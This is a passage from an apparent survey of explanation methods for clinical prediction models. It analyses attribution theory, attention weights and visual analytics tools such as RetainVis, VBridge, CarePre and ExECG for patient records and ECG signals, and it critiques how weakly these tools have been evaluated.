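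However, completeness holds for any baseline, so it cannot be used to choose one. In the two-input model, the scores 0.30 and 0.10 add up to the change in S from the flat line, where S = 0, and the scores 0.02 and 0.10 add up to the change from the normal beat, where S = 0.28. Completeness also applies only to the chosen quantity S, which may be the output before conversion to a probability. Suppose this output rises from −2.0 at the baseline to 1.6 for the patient, which raises the probability from 12% to 83%. An ST segment with an attribution of 1.2 accounts for a third of the 3.6 change in output. Subtracting 1.2 from the patient's output would still leave a probability of 60%.

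*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) holds that completeness gives the size and sign of attributions their meaning. That meaning is narrower than readers tend to assume, because an attribution does not show how the score would respond to a small change in the input. For example, two models might depend only on the ST value and both give a score of 0 at 0 mV and 0.4 at 0.1 mV. In one, the score is still rising at 0.1 mV, and in the other, it peaked at 0.08 mV and is falling. With 0 mV as the baseline, any complete method must give the ST value +0.4 in both, so a doctor who reads "+0.4" cannot tell whether a slightly higher ST segment would raise the score or lower it.

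Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this formally in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the usual implementation of Shapley values. For a class of models as flexible as neural networks, no rule based only on the attribution can do better than guessing, across all models in the class, at inferring how a model behaves near the patient's own values. One therefore cannot conclude from a positive score that increasing the input raises the output, or from a zero score that the model ignores the input. The plain gradient does correctly give the model's response to small enough changes.

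The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for a trained ECG network than for the models in the proof. But Bilodeau and colleagues found that even for a family of very simple curves, the sign of a complete and linear attribution was wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. They also tested networks trained on eight datasets of tables and images, none of them clinical time series, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing. They recommend stating the question first and then querying the model directly. To learn whether a network responds to ST elevation, one can raise the patient's ST segment in 20 small steps and plot the score.

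One score per input cannot fully describe a network whose inputs interact. Ancona and colleagues considered a stricter property than completeness, which is that the scores of every subset of inputs should add up to the change in output when that subset is removed. They proved that gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, the ε-rule, DeepLIFT and occlusion have this property only if the model behaves linearly, in which case all five give the same scores.

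### Forecasts

A classifier has one output to explain, but a forecaster may have dozens. A model that predicts blood pressure for each of the next 24 hours from 48 hourly readings of ten vital signs has 480 inputs and 24 outputs. Each output ŷ(t + h), the forecast h hours ahead, has its own attribution for every input:

A[i, h] = attribution of x_i to ŷ(t + h)

The full explanation is a table of 11,520 numbers. A display can make it manageable by letting the user pick a future hour and see only the attributions for that hour. Explaining the average of the 24 forecasts also shortens the table, but linearity makes the attributions to the average equal the average of the attributions, so opposite effects can cancel. For example, if a dose of a drug raises the forecast by 8 mmHg at one hour and lowers it by 8 mmHg at twelve hours, its effect can disappear from the average. Averaging the absolute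 values of the attributions keeps the drug visible but loses the direction and timing of its effect.

Many forecasting models work recursively, feeding each prediction back in as if it were a measurement. Suppose a model predicts the next hourly value as 0.9 times the latest reading plus 0.1 times the one before. Its forecast two hours ahead is then 0.9 times its own one-hour forecast plus 0.1 times the latest reading. An explanation based only on this last step attributes most of the result to a predicted value. Tracing the calculation back to the data gives weights of 0.91 on the latest reading and 0.09 on the one before. Software that does not do this can present the model's own prediction as the reason for its forecast, without telling the doctor that the value was not measured.

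Event forecasts, such as the risk of cardiac arrest in the next 24 hours, have one output per update, but there is a similar choice between explaining the level of risk and explaining its change since the last update. For example, a patient's risk may have been high for days because of chronic kidney failure and then risen slightly because of a new fever. Integrated Gradients with an average patient as baseline would highlight the kidney failure, and FIT would highlight the fever. A nurse deciding whether to call a doctor tonight probably needs the explanation of the change, and a doctor meeting the patient for the first time needs both.

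## Visual analytics for patient records and hospital admissions

For a patient with 50 hospital visits and three codes per visit, an attribution method returns 150 scores for a single prediction. Visual analytics systems turn these scores into displays that a doctor can search, compare and question. Systems for patient records usually group the recorded events, compute a prediction, score each event, draw the scores in linked views, and recompute them when the user edits the record. *RetainVis* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2018) describes all these steps for a system built on South Korean insurance records, and some of that system's weak points recur in later ones.

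### From insurance records to a list of codes

The data come from South Korea's national health insurance service, which released a sample of about 1.4 million patients, 3% of the population. Each visit has a date and a set of codes for diagnoses, treatments and prescriptions. Kwon and colleagues had the network use the first six months of a patient's year to make two predictions: whether a doctor would first diagnose heart failure in the months that followed, and whether a doctor would first diagnose cataract in that period.

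The raw record has too many codes for a network to learn from, so Kwon and colleagues merged the diagnosis codes into 268 broader categories. They kept only the 500 most frequent of over 7,000 treatments and the 632 most frequent of about 3,800 prescriptions, which together covered 94.7% of the data. Each visit became a row of 1,400 zeros and ones, with a one for each code that appeared at that visit. A rare drug outside the 632 cannot appear in any explanation, even if it was important for the patient.

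Kwon and colleagues also removed patients with fewer than five visits, and matched each patient who developed the disease with ten who did not, of the same sex and age group and with a similar number of visits. This produced groups of 63,030 patients for heart failure and 117,612 for cataract. One in eleven patients in the heart-failure group therefore had the disease, compared with roughly one in 240 people in the whole sample. A model tested on the matched group will produce far more false alarms for each correct alarm in ordinary use than it did in testing.

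### How RETAIN weights visits and codes

The system uses a modified form of RETAIN, a network that Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed so that its calculation could be split into one contribution per code. They developed it on the records of 263,683 patients of Sutter Health, an American hospital group, who had an average of 54 visits each.

RETAIN first gives every code k a short list of learned numbers, its embedding e_k, and adds up the embeddings of the codes in a visit. Two recurrent networks then read the visits from the latest back to the earliest. One produces a single weight α_j for each visit j, and the weights of all visits add up to 1. The other produces a list β_j with one number between −1 and 1 for each position in the embedding, which can strengthen, mute or reverse that part of the visit. The model multiplies each visit's embedding by both sets of weights, adds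 up the results, and computes the score from the total. The contribution of code k at visit j is

contribution(j, k) = α_j × w · (β_j ⊙ e_k)

where w is the list of output weights, ⊙ multiplies two lists position by position, and the dot multiplies them and adds up the products. The contributions of all recorded codes, plus a constant, equal the score exactly.

Suppose the embedding of "hypertension" is (1.0, 0.5) and the output weights are (2, −1). At the latest visit, let α = 0.6 and β = (0.8, 0.2). The code contributes 0.6 × (2 × 0.8 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.90. At an older visit with α = 0.1 and β = (−0.5, 0.4), the same code contributes −0.12, so it lowers the predicted risk. The visit weight α is always positive, so it cannot show whether a code raises or lowers the risk. Choi and colleagues warn that α alone shows which visit was influential but not why.

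Another limit of the formula is that it holds α and β fixed, although both depend on the codes. Suppose the latest visit has 60% of the visit weight and its only contribution is 0.90 from hypertension, while the other visits share 40% and contribute 0.60. If someone deletes the hypertension code, the recurrent network may give the other visits 80% of the weight. Their contribution would double to 1.20, and the total would fall from 1.50 to 1.20. Removing a code with a contribution of 0.90 would then lower the score by only 0.30. In the terms of the previous section, the contribution is gradient × input with the attention weights frozen.

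### What RetainVis adds

The most useful addition in RetainEX, Kwon and colleagues' version of the network, is the time between visits. Basic RETAIN uses the order of the visits but not the gaps between them, so it treats three visits in a week the same as three in five months. RetainEX receives each gap Δt as Δt, 1/Δt and 1/log(e + Δt). For a gap of 7 days these are 7, 0.14 and 0.44, and for 60 days they are 60, 0.02 and 0.24, so the network can learn to discount old events sharply or gently. RetainEX also processes the visits in both directions and has two embeddings per code, one for computing the attention weights and another that the weights multiply to produce the score.

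| Model | Heart failure, AUROC | Heart failure, average precision | Cataract, AUROC | Cataract, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 0.906 | 0.694 | 0.953 | 0.834 |
| RETAIN | 0.905 | 0.729 | 0.959 | 0.835 |
| RetainEX without time gaps | 0.946 | 0.769 | 0.975 | 0.870 |
| RetainEX | 0.954 | 0.818 | 0.975 | 0.878 |

Average precision summarises the share of flagged patients who have the disease as the cut-off varies. Including time gaps improved predictions for heart failure but hardly at all for cataract. RetainEX without time gaps outperformed RETAIN, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to the second embedding. However, the two models also differ in reading direction, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. On a harder task, predicting the main illness at the next visit, RETAIN did worse than a rule that always predicted the patient's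 most frequent past illness.

The display has five linked areas. The Overview sums each patient's contributions per code and plots every patient as a point on a map, placing patients with similar contributions close together. When a user draws a loop around a group of points, charts of sex, age, risk and leading codes update for that group. The Patient Summary shows how the contributions of nine codes changed over time in the group. The Patient List shows each person as a row of boxes, one per visit, colored red if the visit raised the score and blue if it lowered it. Patient Details shows the predicted risk after each visit and plots each code at a height that shows its contribution.

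The Patient Editor lets a user test what-if questions by adding or removing a code or moving a visit to another date. The network then recomputes the whole prediction, including the attention weights, so the edit shows the fall of 0.30 in the example above, not the contribution of 0.90.

Users can also tell the model that a code should contribute more or less. The software adjusts the output embedding for 10 to 20 steps to minimise exp(−s_pos + s_neg), where s_pos is the sum of the contributions the user wants raised and s_neg the sum of those the user wants lowered. This takes less than a second and does not change the attention weights. But all patients share the embedding, so a correction made for one person changes the scores of everyone with that code. After making corrections for one or two patients, Kwon and colleagues saw the mean predicted risk on a test set rise from 0.812 to 0.814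 and interpreted this as better performance, but the mean would also rise if the model assigned higher risk to healthy people.

### The heart-failure case

Kwon and colleagues demonstrate the system through a fictitious analyst named Jane, who studies heart failure. Jane loads 3,724 patients who developed the disease, circles a cluster of 564 with an average predicted risk of 0.97, and finds three subgroups within it. In one, hypertension and the heart drug bisoprolol rank highest. In another, 230 patients share a code from Sasang medicine, a Korean tradition that sorts people into four constitutional types. The third is older, with an average age of 74.7 against 66.7.

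The 3,724 patients and their ten controls each make 40,964 people, exactly the number on whom Kwon and colleagues trained the model. Jane was therefore almost certainly exploring training data, where a network can reach an average of 0.97 partly by memorizing.

She then looks for failures and finds a patient who developed heart failure despite a score of 0.076. The record contains head, leg and body injuries in May, followed by painkillers. Jane removes the injuries and the painkillers, moves the later visits closer together, instructs the model to raise the contributions of hypertension, ischaemic heart disease, aspirin and a bilirubin test, and retrains it. The score rises to 0.600. She suspects that the injuries had hidden the disease, but she changed at least three things at once, and one of them was an instruction to raise the score. To test her idea, she would have had to remove only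 the injuries.

The leading codes across all heart-failure patients call for similar caution. Kwon and colleagues note that these codes agree with medical knowledge. Hypertension had the highest average contribution per patient (0.532), and bisoprolol had the highest per occurrence among drugs (0.523). Carvedilol, which doctors prescribe for heart failure, is also high on both lists. The leading treatment codes include CK-MB, a blood test for heart muscle damage, but the record shows only that someone ordered it. Here too, the network may be learning from the doctor's concern. Its predictions could then be accurate and its explanations plausible without giving that doctor any new warning.

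Two medical experts who commented on the system were unsure that clinicians needed so much detail. One wanted a "conversation partner" that would point out a few things worth discussing, and warned that doctors would have to verify every extra score. Kwon and colleagues therefore recommended the full system for researchers and a simpler one for clinicians. They also stated that nobody had tested whether the system's features help users solve problems.

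### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Many systems show attention weights as if they measured importance. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption in *Attention is not Explanation*, and they list RETAIN among the works that make such claims for attention. Their experiments used networks that read text, including MIMIC discharge summaries used to detect diabetes and to tell acute from chronic anaemia.

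Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should rank the words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For recurrent networks on the MIMIC tasks, τ between attention and gradients was between 0.38 and 0.47. They also shuffled the weights or searched for very different ones, and very often found some that left the output unchanged. In one film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the network gave the same score of 0.01 both times. They concluded that showing the highlighted words as the reason for a prediction would mislead a reader.

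*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that the conclusion depends on how explanation is defined, and that a fair test has to involve the whole model. Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights but left the rest of the trained network unchanged, and a network trained together with its attention layer would never have produced those substitutes. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete networks to give the same predictions with different attention, which was difficult and worked better on some tasks than others. They also moved the weights into a simpler network that processes each word separately. This network performed better with the original weights than when it was trained alone, so those weights carried information about the words. The weights from the networks trained to have different attention did poorly on the same test.

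According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), the reply conceded that on some datasets a network with equal weights on every word did about as well as one with learned attention, so for those tasks the weights could explain little. The survey also describes an experiment by Serrano and Smith (2019), who deleted words in order of attention. Deleting the words with the most weight affected the output more than deleting those with the least, but they often had to delete many words before the decision changed.

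Jain and Wallace's results suggest that their criticism applies only partly to RETAIN. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that handles each word separately before averaging, the agreement between attention weights and gradients rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia. In a recurrent network, the representation of word 40 includes information from words 1 to 39, so a high weight at position 40 does not necessarily mean that word 40 mattered. RETAIN uses recurrent networks only to choose the weights and keeps the visits themselves separate until the output, so its contributions are better founded than a plain attention map. They still do not explain why the network chose those weights, and users cannot see how the weights shift after a deletion until they make it.

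Plain attention also does poorly on clinical time series when judged for plausibility. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) tests whether the highest-scored measurements in MIMIC are those that SOFA, a standard score of organ failure, counts as severe. Raw attention weights reached an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57 across four network designs, barely better than guessing. This does not prove the weights unfaithful, because a network may predict better by using something other than the most abnormal values, but the weights were a poor guide to the worst readings. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) says the best approach for interpreting clinical networks "still remains unclear", and one of its two main questions is whether attention improves explanations.

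### Linking scores back to the patient's own data

Doctors are familiar with the codes in RetainVis, but models of intensive care and surgery often receive summaries, such as the standard deviation of blood pressure during an operation. A high score for such a number may mean nothing to the person reading it. *VBridge* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem. The researchers worked with six clinicians from a children's hospital in Zhejiang, China, who had 8.5 to 29 years of experience. They showed each clinician a mock-up in an hour-long interview, built a prototype over three months, and watched three of the clinicians use it.

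The clinicians described three barriers. They did not recognise the model's features, they could not trace a score back to the measurements behind it, and they had no comparison group to show whether a value was unusual. One estimated that checking the original records by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes. Cheng and colleagues also saw that senior doctors tended to read the record first, form an opinion, and then compare it with the model's prediction. Clinicians without a clear opinion started from the prediction and its explanation and searched the record for support.

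VBridge forecasts five kinds of complication after heart surgery, using data on 1,826 children, of whom 456 (25%) had complications. The VBridge paper does not describe its models as deep networks. A program tried eight types of classifier and kept the best for each complication. VBridge explains the forecasts with SHAP values, which work with any model, so its lessons about how to display explanations carry over to deep networks with similar inputs.

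The system links each feature to the raw measurements it summarises. When a doctor selects "mean oxygen saturation", the display opens the original curve beside the score and draws a line between them. Features are grouped in a hierarchy, so a doctor can read one score for everything measured during surgery, then open it to see pulse, and open pulse to see its mean and trend. A what-if button moves an abnormal value to the nearest edge of the reference range and recomputes the prediction.

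Cheng and colleagues define the normal range as the 95% confidence interval of the mean in a group of similar children without complications. Taken literally, this is far too narrow. With 550 children, the interval extends only 0.08 standard deviations either side of the mean, and about 93% of those children would fall outside it. Many values look normal in the published examples, so the software may use a wider range than the one described. This matters because clinicians based much of their reasoning on the arrows that mark abnormal values.

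VBridge also shades the influential stretches of a curve. Deleting a few measurements out of thousands hardly changes a prediction, so Cheng and colleagues measure influence on a feature calculated from the curve, such as its mean. They replace one window of the curve with a straight line, recalculate the feature, and record how much it changed. The calculation doesn't use the prediction, so the shading shows which part of the curve made the mean high or low.

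In one case study, a clinician with ten years of experience reviewed the case of a two-month-old infant with a high predicted risk of cardiac complications. Long surgery and a long time on the heart-lung machine topped the list of factors, as he expected, but moving either to the normal range did not noticeably change the prediction. He then opened the curves for lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen. He first blamed the heart-lung machine, but lactate was already high at 3:11 pm, too soon for the machine to be the cause, since it had taken over at about 3 pm. A drop in the pulse at about 2:30 pm, which he interpreted as a rescue, seemed a more likely cause. He reached this explanation through the link to the raw data, and probably would not have done so from a list of scores.

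He then pressed the "explain" button to learn whether the model had noticed the drop. The shading mostly covered the period on the machine, and he concluded that the model had paid attention to slightly different things than he would have. The shading could not support that conclusion, because the model receives only summaries of the curve and the shading refers to those summaries.

In the other case study, a clinician with 20 years of experience reviewed the case of an 11-month-old, found nothing alarming, and judged complications unlikely. The model predicted lung complications. The explanation pointed to low carbon dioxide in the exhaled breath, raised carboxyhaemoglobin (haemoglobin bound to carbon monoxide), and red blood cells of uneven size. The clinician said she had never used carboxyhaemoglobin to judge this risk, but that the blood cells suggested an anaemia that might make the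 child prone to infection, and she came to agree with the model.

Cheng and colleagues do not report whether the child had complications, so it is unclear whether the explanation corrected an experienced doctor's oversight or led the doctor to abandon a correct judgement. The four clinicians interviewed afterwards praised the system, but all four had taken part in its design. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that starting from the prediction may encourage people to look only for evidence that supports it, and that they did not measure this.

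### What-if edits and treatment

*CarePre* (Jin, Cui and colleagues, 2020) extends RETAIN to forecast several diagnoses at once from MIMIC records. On patients with heart disease, one extended model did about as well as five separate RETAIN models (AUROC 0.831 against 0.829). The system also finds similar patients by aligning their sequences of events with the current patient's, and shows what happened to them in a flow diagram. Users can add, remove or move events and save the edited versions side by side, which Jin and colleagues present as a way to compare treatment plans.

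A lung specialist's session shows the danger. The display marked heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, as the event that most reduced a patient's risk of obstructive chronic bronchitis. He doubted this because he knew of no direct effect. He then opened the records of similar patients. None of the eight who had received heparin developed the disease, while those without heparin did, and he took this as confirmation. When he deleted heparin from the original patient's record, the predicted risk of lung disease rose, which seemed to confirm the effect again.

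All three observations come from the same hospital data. If patients who received heparin differed in some other way, for example because doctors gave it during longer stays for other illnesses, the network would learn that association, and both the similar patients and the edit would reflect it. When a user deletes a drug from a record, the model predicts the outcome as it would for a patient who did not get the drug, which is different from predicting the effect of withholding it. Jin and colleagues nevertheless report that doctors considered the editing feature the highlight of the system. One compared it favourably with randomised trials because it can handle combinations of treatments, and another suggested that junior doctors could use it to try out insulin doses.

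Of the systems here, CarePre had the most independent evaluators. A heart specialist and the lung specialist worked through cases with it, and seven other physicians, none of whom had taken part in the pilot study, used it and answered questions. They found it useful but overwhelming at first, and some asked for a printed report instead. Two of the Chinese doctors doubted that their hospitals' records, much of them free text, were good enough for the system to use.

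### Early warning and symptom forecasts

Hospitals use early-warning scores, which add up points for abnormal vital signs. xAI-EWS, a Danish system, replaces the points with a convolutional network that forecasts sepsis, acute kidney injury and acute lung injury. The network takes as input the past 24 hours of 33 measurements (six vital signs and 27 laboratory values). The developers trained and tested it on 163,050 hospital admissions. For sepsis, the AUROC was 0.92 at onset and 0.80 a day earlier. Average precision fell much further, from 0.43 to 0.08, because only 2.4% of admissions involved sepsis. Most early alarms would therefore be false.

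The explanation comes from deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation. The screen shows the ten most relevant measurements as rows of dots over time. Larger dots mark values the network relied on more, and colour shows whether the value was high or low. For one patient with a 76% risk of sepsis, the top rows were breathing rate, pulse and the blood protein albumin. A second screen pools all patients with the condition, so a clinician can see, for example, that the model generally links high creatinine with kidney injury. Emergency clinicians discussed the results with the developers, which guided the design, but there was no separate evaluation by users. Oxygen measurements were missing, so the developers defined lung injury by whether patients received breathing support. This complicates the explanation, because the network predicts a staff decision as much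 as the state of the lungs.

*L-VISP* (Floricel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) forecasts over a much longer period. It uses records of 937 patients who had radiation treatment for head and neck cancer at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. Patients rated symptoms such as dry mucus, loss of taste and difficulty swallowing from 0 to 10. An LSTM that reads the sequence in both directions uses the ratings from before treatment, at its end, and six weeks and six months later to predict nine ratings at twelve months.

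The explanations come from a second LSTM, designed to show which symptoms and time points it uses. Floricel and colleagues describe it as looking inside the forecasting network, but they trained it separately, so its importance scores describe its own calculations. They also left out past ratings of the symptom being predicted, so that these would not dominate. The display therefore cannot show how much the forecast relies on those ratings, even though a patient's taste at six months, for example, is probably the best guide to taste at twelve. Some of the highlighted ratings are also estimates that the forecasting network filled in where data were missing.

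The system's comparison of forecasts with actual ratings was more informative. The forecasts were too high for the group of patients with severe symptoms and too low for the group with mild ones, an error that an average over all patients can hide. In the importance display, swallowing and tooth problems appeared linked, which the oncologist could not explain and wanted to investigate. He was less interested in how the model worked than in the chance that a given group of patients would have any symptom rated above five. Everyone who evaluated L-VISP is a co-author of the paper.

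### Forecasts for hospital planners

Hospital planners need to know how many patients will arrive more than which patients are ill. A literature search found no deep-learning forecast of admissions or emergency arrivals that included an explanation designed for planners, so there is no evidence on what such an explanation would show them or whether it would improve staffing.

Adding up the predictions of a patient-level model is a poor way to forecast the total number of cases. The sum equals the expected number only if one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% becomes ill. RetainEX was trained on a group in which 9% developed heart failure, compared with about 0.4% in the full sample, so adding up its risks for the whole population could overestimate the number of patients many times over. A planner would also want to separate the effect of the weekday, the season or an influenza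 wave from a one-off surge, which the contributions of individual diagnoses do not show.

### What the case studies can establish

| System | What it forecasts | Who evaluated it |
|---|---|---|
| RetainVis | Heart failure or cataract within months | A fictitious analyst; comments from two medical experts |
| VBridge | Complications after children's heart surgery | Four clinicians, all from the design study |
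| CarePre | Several future diagnoses | Two doctors in case studies; seven others in interviews |
| xAI-EWS | Sepsis, kidney injury and lung injury within a day | Clinicians consulted during development |
| L-VISP | Symptoms a year after cancer treatment | Two data modellers, an oncologist and the design team, all co-authors |

These evaluations do show that doctors with no training in machine learning could operate VBridge and CarePre after an introduction, and a clinician used VBridge to rule out his own first hypothesis. The displays also exposed faults that accuracy figures don't show. L-VISP revealed the errors at both ends of the severity scale, and Cheng and colleagues traced an apparent cardiac arrest to a faulty sensor. Finding such faults may be reason enough for model developers to use these tools.

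None of the studies measured whether clinicians made better decisions or compared the same doctors with and without the explanation. The published cases are ones in which the tool led to an interesting finding. The evaluators' approval is also hard to interpret, especially when they had helped design the system. Floricel and colleagues count the oncologist's wish to show the results to patients as a sign of trust, but an oncologist could react the same way to a persuasive display of a wrong forecast.

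Cheng and colleagues could have run a basic test with the data they had, because they knew which of the 1,826 children had complications. Each of their four clinicians could have judged 40 of these children, half with the prediction alone and half with the explanation added, and the researchers could have counted the correct answers. This would have given only 80 judgements for each condition. If the clinicians were right about 75% of the time, a difference of less than about 13 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Detecting a smaller benefit or harm would take many more clinicians than any of these projects recruited.

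## Visual analytics for ECG and EEG signals

RetainVis shows a doctor a score beside the word "hypertension", but the individual values in an ECG have no names. A ten-second, twelve-lead ECG sampled 250 times a second contains 30,000 voltages. Sample 1,240 of lead V4 means nothing until someone sees which wave it falls in, so a display has to put the attributions on the drawn signal and let the reader identify the waves. Even that is difficult with an EEG, because the features deep networks extract from it lack a direct connection to neurophysiology, as Wang and colleagues note, and the reader may find no spike or slow wave to identify.

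Cardiologists also learn to read the ECG in a fixed layout, usually a grid of three rows and four columns on squared paper, with a calibration mark showing the height of 1 mV. They measure a PR interval by counting squares, which they cannot do when a heatmap stretches one lead across the screen. Jang and Jo say they wrote their own software partly because general-purpose explanation tools do not draw the standard chart.

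Few developers check their explanations with the people who would use them. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 213 studies of explainable AI in cardiology. Of those studies, 43% did not validate their explanations and only 11% involved clinical experts.

### Editing a signal until the prediction flips

A group at the University of Konstanz in Germany has built several tools for networks that classify a single signal. *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues, 2023) describes the most elaborate one. The software uses up to nine methods to precompute attributions for every recording in a dataset. It ranks the methods by how far the network's accuracy falls when the points each one scored highest are altered, with random points as a comparison.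 It then draws scatter plots in which each dot is a recording and similar recordings are close together. It makes separate sets of plots for the raw signals, their frequency content, the activations of the network's last layer and each method's attributions. Each set uses eight layout techniques, so the total can pass a hundred, and the software hides or shrinks the plots in which the classes overlap.

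Selecting a dot on a scatter plot opens that recording as a line plot with the attributions shown as colours behind it. The user can drag a point up or down, and the software smooths the neighbouring points. The user can also replace a stretch of the recording with its average or with part of an artificial signal optimised to make the network predict a chosen class. The software can also generate a counterfactual by itself, guided by the nearest recording of the other class. The edited recording then appears as a new dot on the scatter plots, joined to the old one by a line.

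Schlegel and colleagues demonstrated this on FordA, a collection of 500-point engine-noise recordings that a network classifies as normal or abnormal. Two signal-processing engineers, but no clinicians, advised them during development. Engine noise resembles an EEG in that most people see no pattern in either.

In the first of three use cases, an analyst compares the scatter plots to learn what the network has picked up. The recordings formed no useful groups when plotted by raw signal and weak groups when plotted by frequency content. Activations separated the two predicted classes, and attributions separated them further. The separation by attributions is less informative than it looks, because many attribution methods divide up the network's own score, so recordings with high and low scores will tend to have different attributions whatever the network has learned. The software also gives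 separation by predicted class more weight than separation by true class when it decides which plots to show. A user should therefore expect tidy clusters from a bad network as well as a good one.

In the second use case, Schlegel and colleagues looked for the decision boundary, where the network's prediction changes. They took one misclassified and one correctly classified recording, both with confident predictions, and generated a counterfactual for each. Correcting the wrong prediction required changing a large part of the signal, and the network remained unsure. Making the correct prediction wrong took only a slight change, after which the network was highly confident in the wrong answer. This would be worth knowing in a hospital because a correct diagnosis can depend on a small detail, though two hand-picked recordings cannot show how often that happens.

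In the third use case, on the reasons for misclassification, Schlegel and colleagues edited one misclassified recording until the network, which had a test accuracy of 89.3%, changed its prediction. The same edit did not change the prediction of a larger network with 92.8% accuracy until they also reshaped other parts of the signal. They concluded that the larger network had learned something different and more robust. The experiment supports the claim of a difference well. The evidence for robustness is weaker, because the larger network had also misclassified the recording and the edits showed only that its wrong prediction was harder to change.

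The engineers found that changing single points with high attributions was not enough to flip a prediction, and that they had to lower the whole region around such a point. Schlegel and colleagues had expected attributions to mark regions, but the attributions mostly marked isolated points. A cardiologist, who thinks in waves and intervals, would have the same trouble with a map of isolated points.

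Schlegel, Rauscher and Keim (2024), in *Interactive Counterfactual Generation for Univariate Time Series*, applied the idea to heartbeats. Their tool, listed as ICFTS in the University of Konstanz's *Explainable AI for Time Series*, also draws each beat as a dot on a map. Here, the software converts every point on the map back into a heartbeat, runs the network on it, and colours the background by the prediction. A user can drag a dot into a region of another colour and watch the beat change shape.

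The heartbeats come from ECG5000, which has one lead and 140 points per beat. Of its 500 training beats, 469 belong to two classes. The other three classes share 31, and one of them has only two. Two colours dominated the map, and Schlegel and colleagues concluded that the network had underfitted the rare classes. Its test accuracy of 89% did not reveal this, since a network that recognised only the two large classes could score 94% on the training beats. The display therefore exposed a fault, at least to model builders.

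The tool needs more work before it can provide explanations for doctors. Beats generated near the edge of the map tend to be implausible, and the layout algorithm is partly random, so a second run can produce a different map. The tool also handles only one lead, so it cannot be used for bundle branch block, which requires comparing V1 with V6. Schlegel and colleagues claim significant improvements in user understanding, but they base this on their own exploration of the data and did not measure anyone's understanding.

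### A whole dataset on one screen

A line chart with a coloured background works well for one recording but poorly for a thousand. *Interactive dense pixel visualizations for time series and model attribution explanations* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023) presents DAVOTS, which draws each recording as a single row of pixels. From left to right, the row contains the signal, the network's activations, the attributions and the prediction, with a small histogram after each of the first three. Colour represents value, so a peak in the signal appears as a dark dot. The software sorts the rows by similarity, so recordings with a common pattern form visible bands.

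The patterns that appear depend on which column is sorted. Sorting always produces bands in the column it uses, because it places similar rows together, so only the other columns provide evidence. When Schlegel and Keim sorted engine-noise recordings by attribution, bands also appeared in the signals. When they sorted by signal, the bands in the attributions were faint or missing. Taken at face value, this means that recordings with similar explanations had similar signals, but similar signals did not reliably get similar explanations. Two patients with nearly the same ECG could therefore get different heatmaps.

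The sorting in DAVOTS compares signals point by point, so it can treat two identical shapes as different if one starts slightly later. Some attribution methods multiply by the input, which would copy bands from the signals into the attributions even if the network ignored them. Schlegel and Keim call their findings preliminary, and they were the tool's only users. DAVOTS also needs one pixel per value, so a 12-lead ECG of 30,000 values would fill almost eight 3,840-pixel-wide screens side by side, before adding the attributions.

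### ExECG and the 12-lead chart

Jang and Jo, of the Seoul company Medical AI, designed ExECG, a Python library with three stages, for researchers who want to run several explanation methods on their own ECG network. Because networks expect input in different forms, the wrapper takes every ECG in one standard arrangement of recordings, leads and time points, rearranges it for the particular network, and converts the raw output into probabilities. It also gives the other stages access to the network's activations and gradients. The explainer runs six attribution methods, a counterfactual generator and the concept test TCAV through the same command. Jang and Jo supply the trained ECG generator and a set of labelled concept recordings, which users of general software would have to find or make themselves.

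The visualizer can place a strip of colour under a lead, lay a counterfactual over the original trace, or combine everything in the standard grid with calibration marks. The combined chart shows the patient's ECG in blue, the counterfactual in green, the attributions as background shading, and the concept scores in a panel. A cardiologist could find lead V4 on it without instructions. But the chart mixes explanations of different scope. The shading and the green trace concern this patient, while a TCAV score describes the network's behaviour over many recordings, so a reader could easily mistake "atrial fibrillation: significant" for a statement about the patient.

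The colour strip also has limited time resolution. In Jang and Jo's examples, it averages attributions over 25 samples, or 100 ms at 250 samples a second, which is about the length of a P wave. It can show that something near the P wave matters, but it cannot cleanly separate the wave from the flat stretch beside it.

Jang and Jo ran the six attribution methods on their atrial fibrillation network and on a second network that estimates blood potassium levels. For the atrial fibrillation network, four of the methods highlighted the P-wave region. Too much potassium makes the T wave tall and pointed, widens the QRS complex and lengthens the PR interval.

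| Method | Atrial fibrillation network | Potassium network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain saliency map | P-wave region | T wave |
| SmoothGrad | P-wave region | T wave |
| Grad-CAM | P-wave region | Broad, from QRS to T wave |
| Guided Grad-CAM | P-wave region | Many regions, noisy |
| Integrated Gradients | Elsewhere | T wave |
| Grad-CAM++ | Elsewhere | Broad, from QRS to T wave |

Integrated Gradients was an outlier for atrial fibrillation but agreed with the plain saliency map for potassium, while Grad-CAM showed the opposite pattern. Only the plain saliency map and its noise-averaged version, SmoothGrad, agreed in both cases. A user therefore cannot tell from one network which methods to trust on the next, and the result of a majority vote depends partly on how many related methods the library includes.

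Agreement between methods justifies a hypothesis. If four methods highlight the P wave, the user can flatten the P waves, run the network again, and see whether the predicted risk of atrial fibrillation rises. The wrapper makes this test possible in a few lines of code, though Jang and Jo do not report running it. Disagreement does not show that the network is unreliable or that one of the maps is wrong, because the methods measure different things. But it means that a user who shows a colleague only one of the six maps has made a choice that affects the conclusion.

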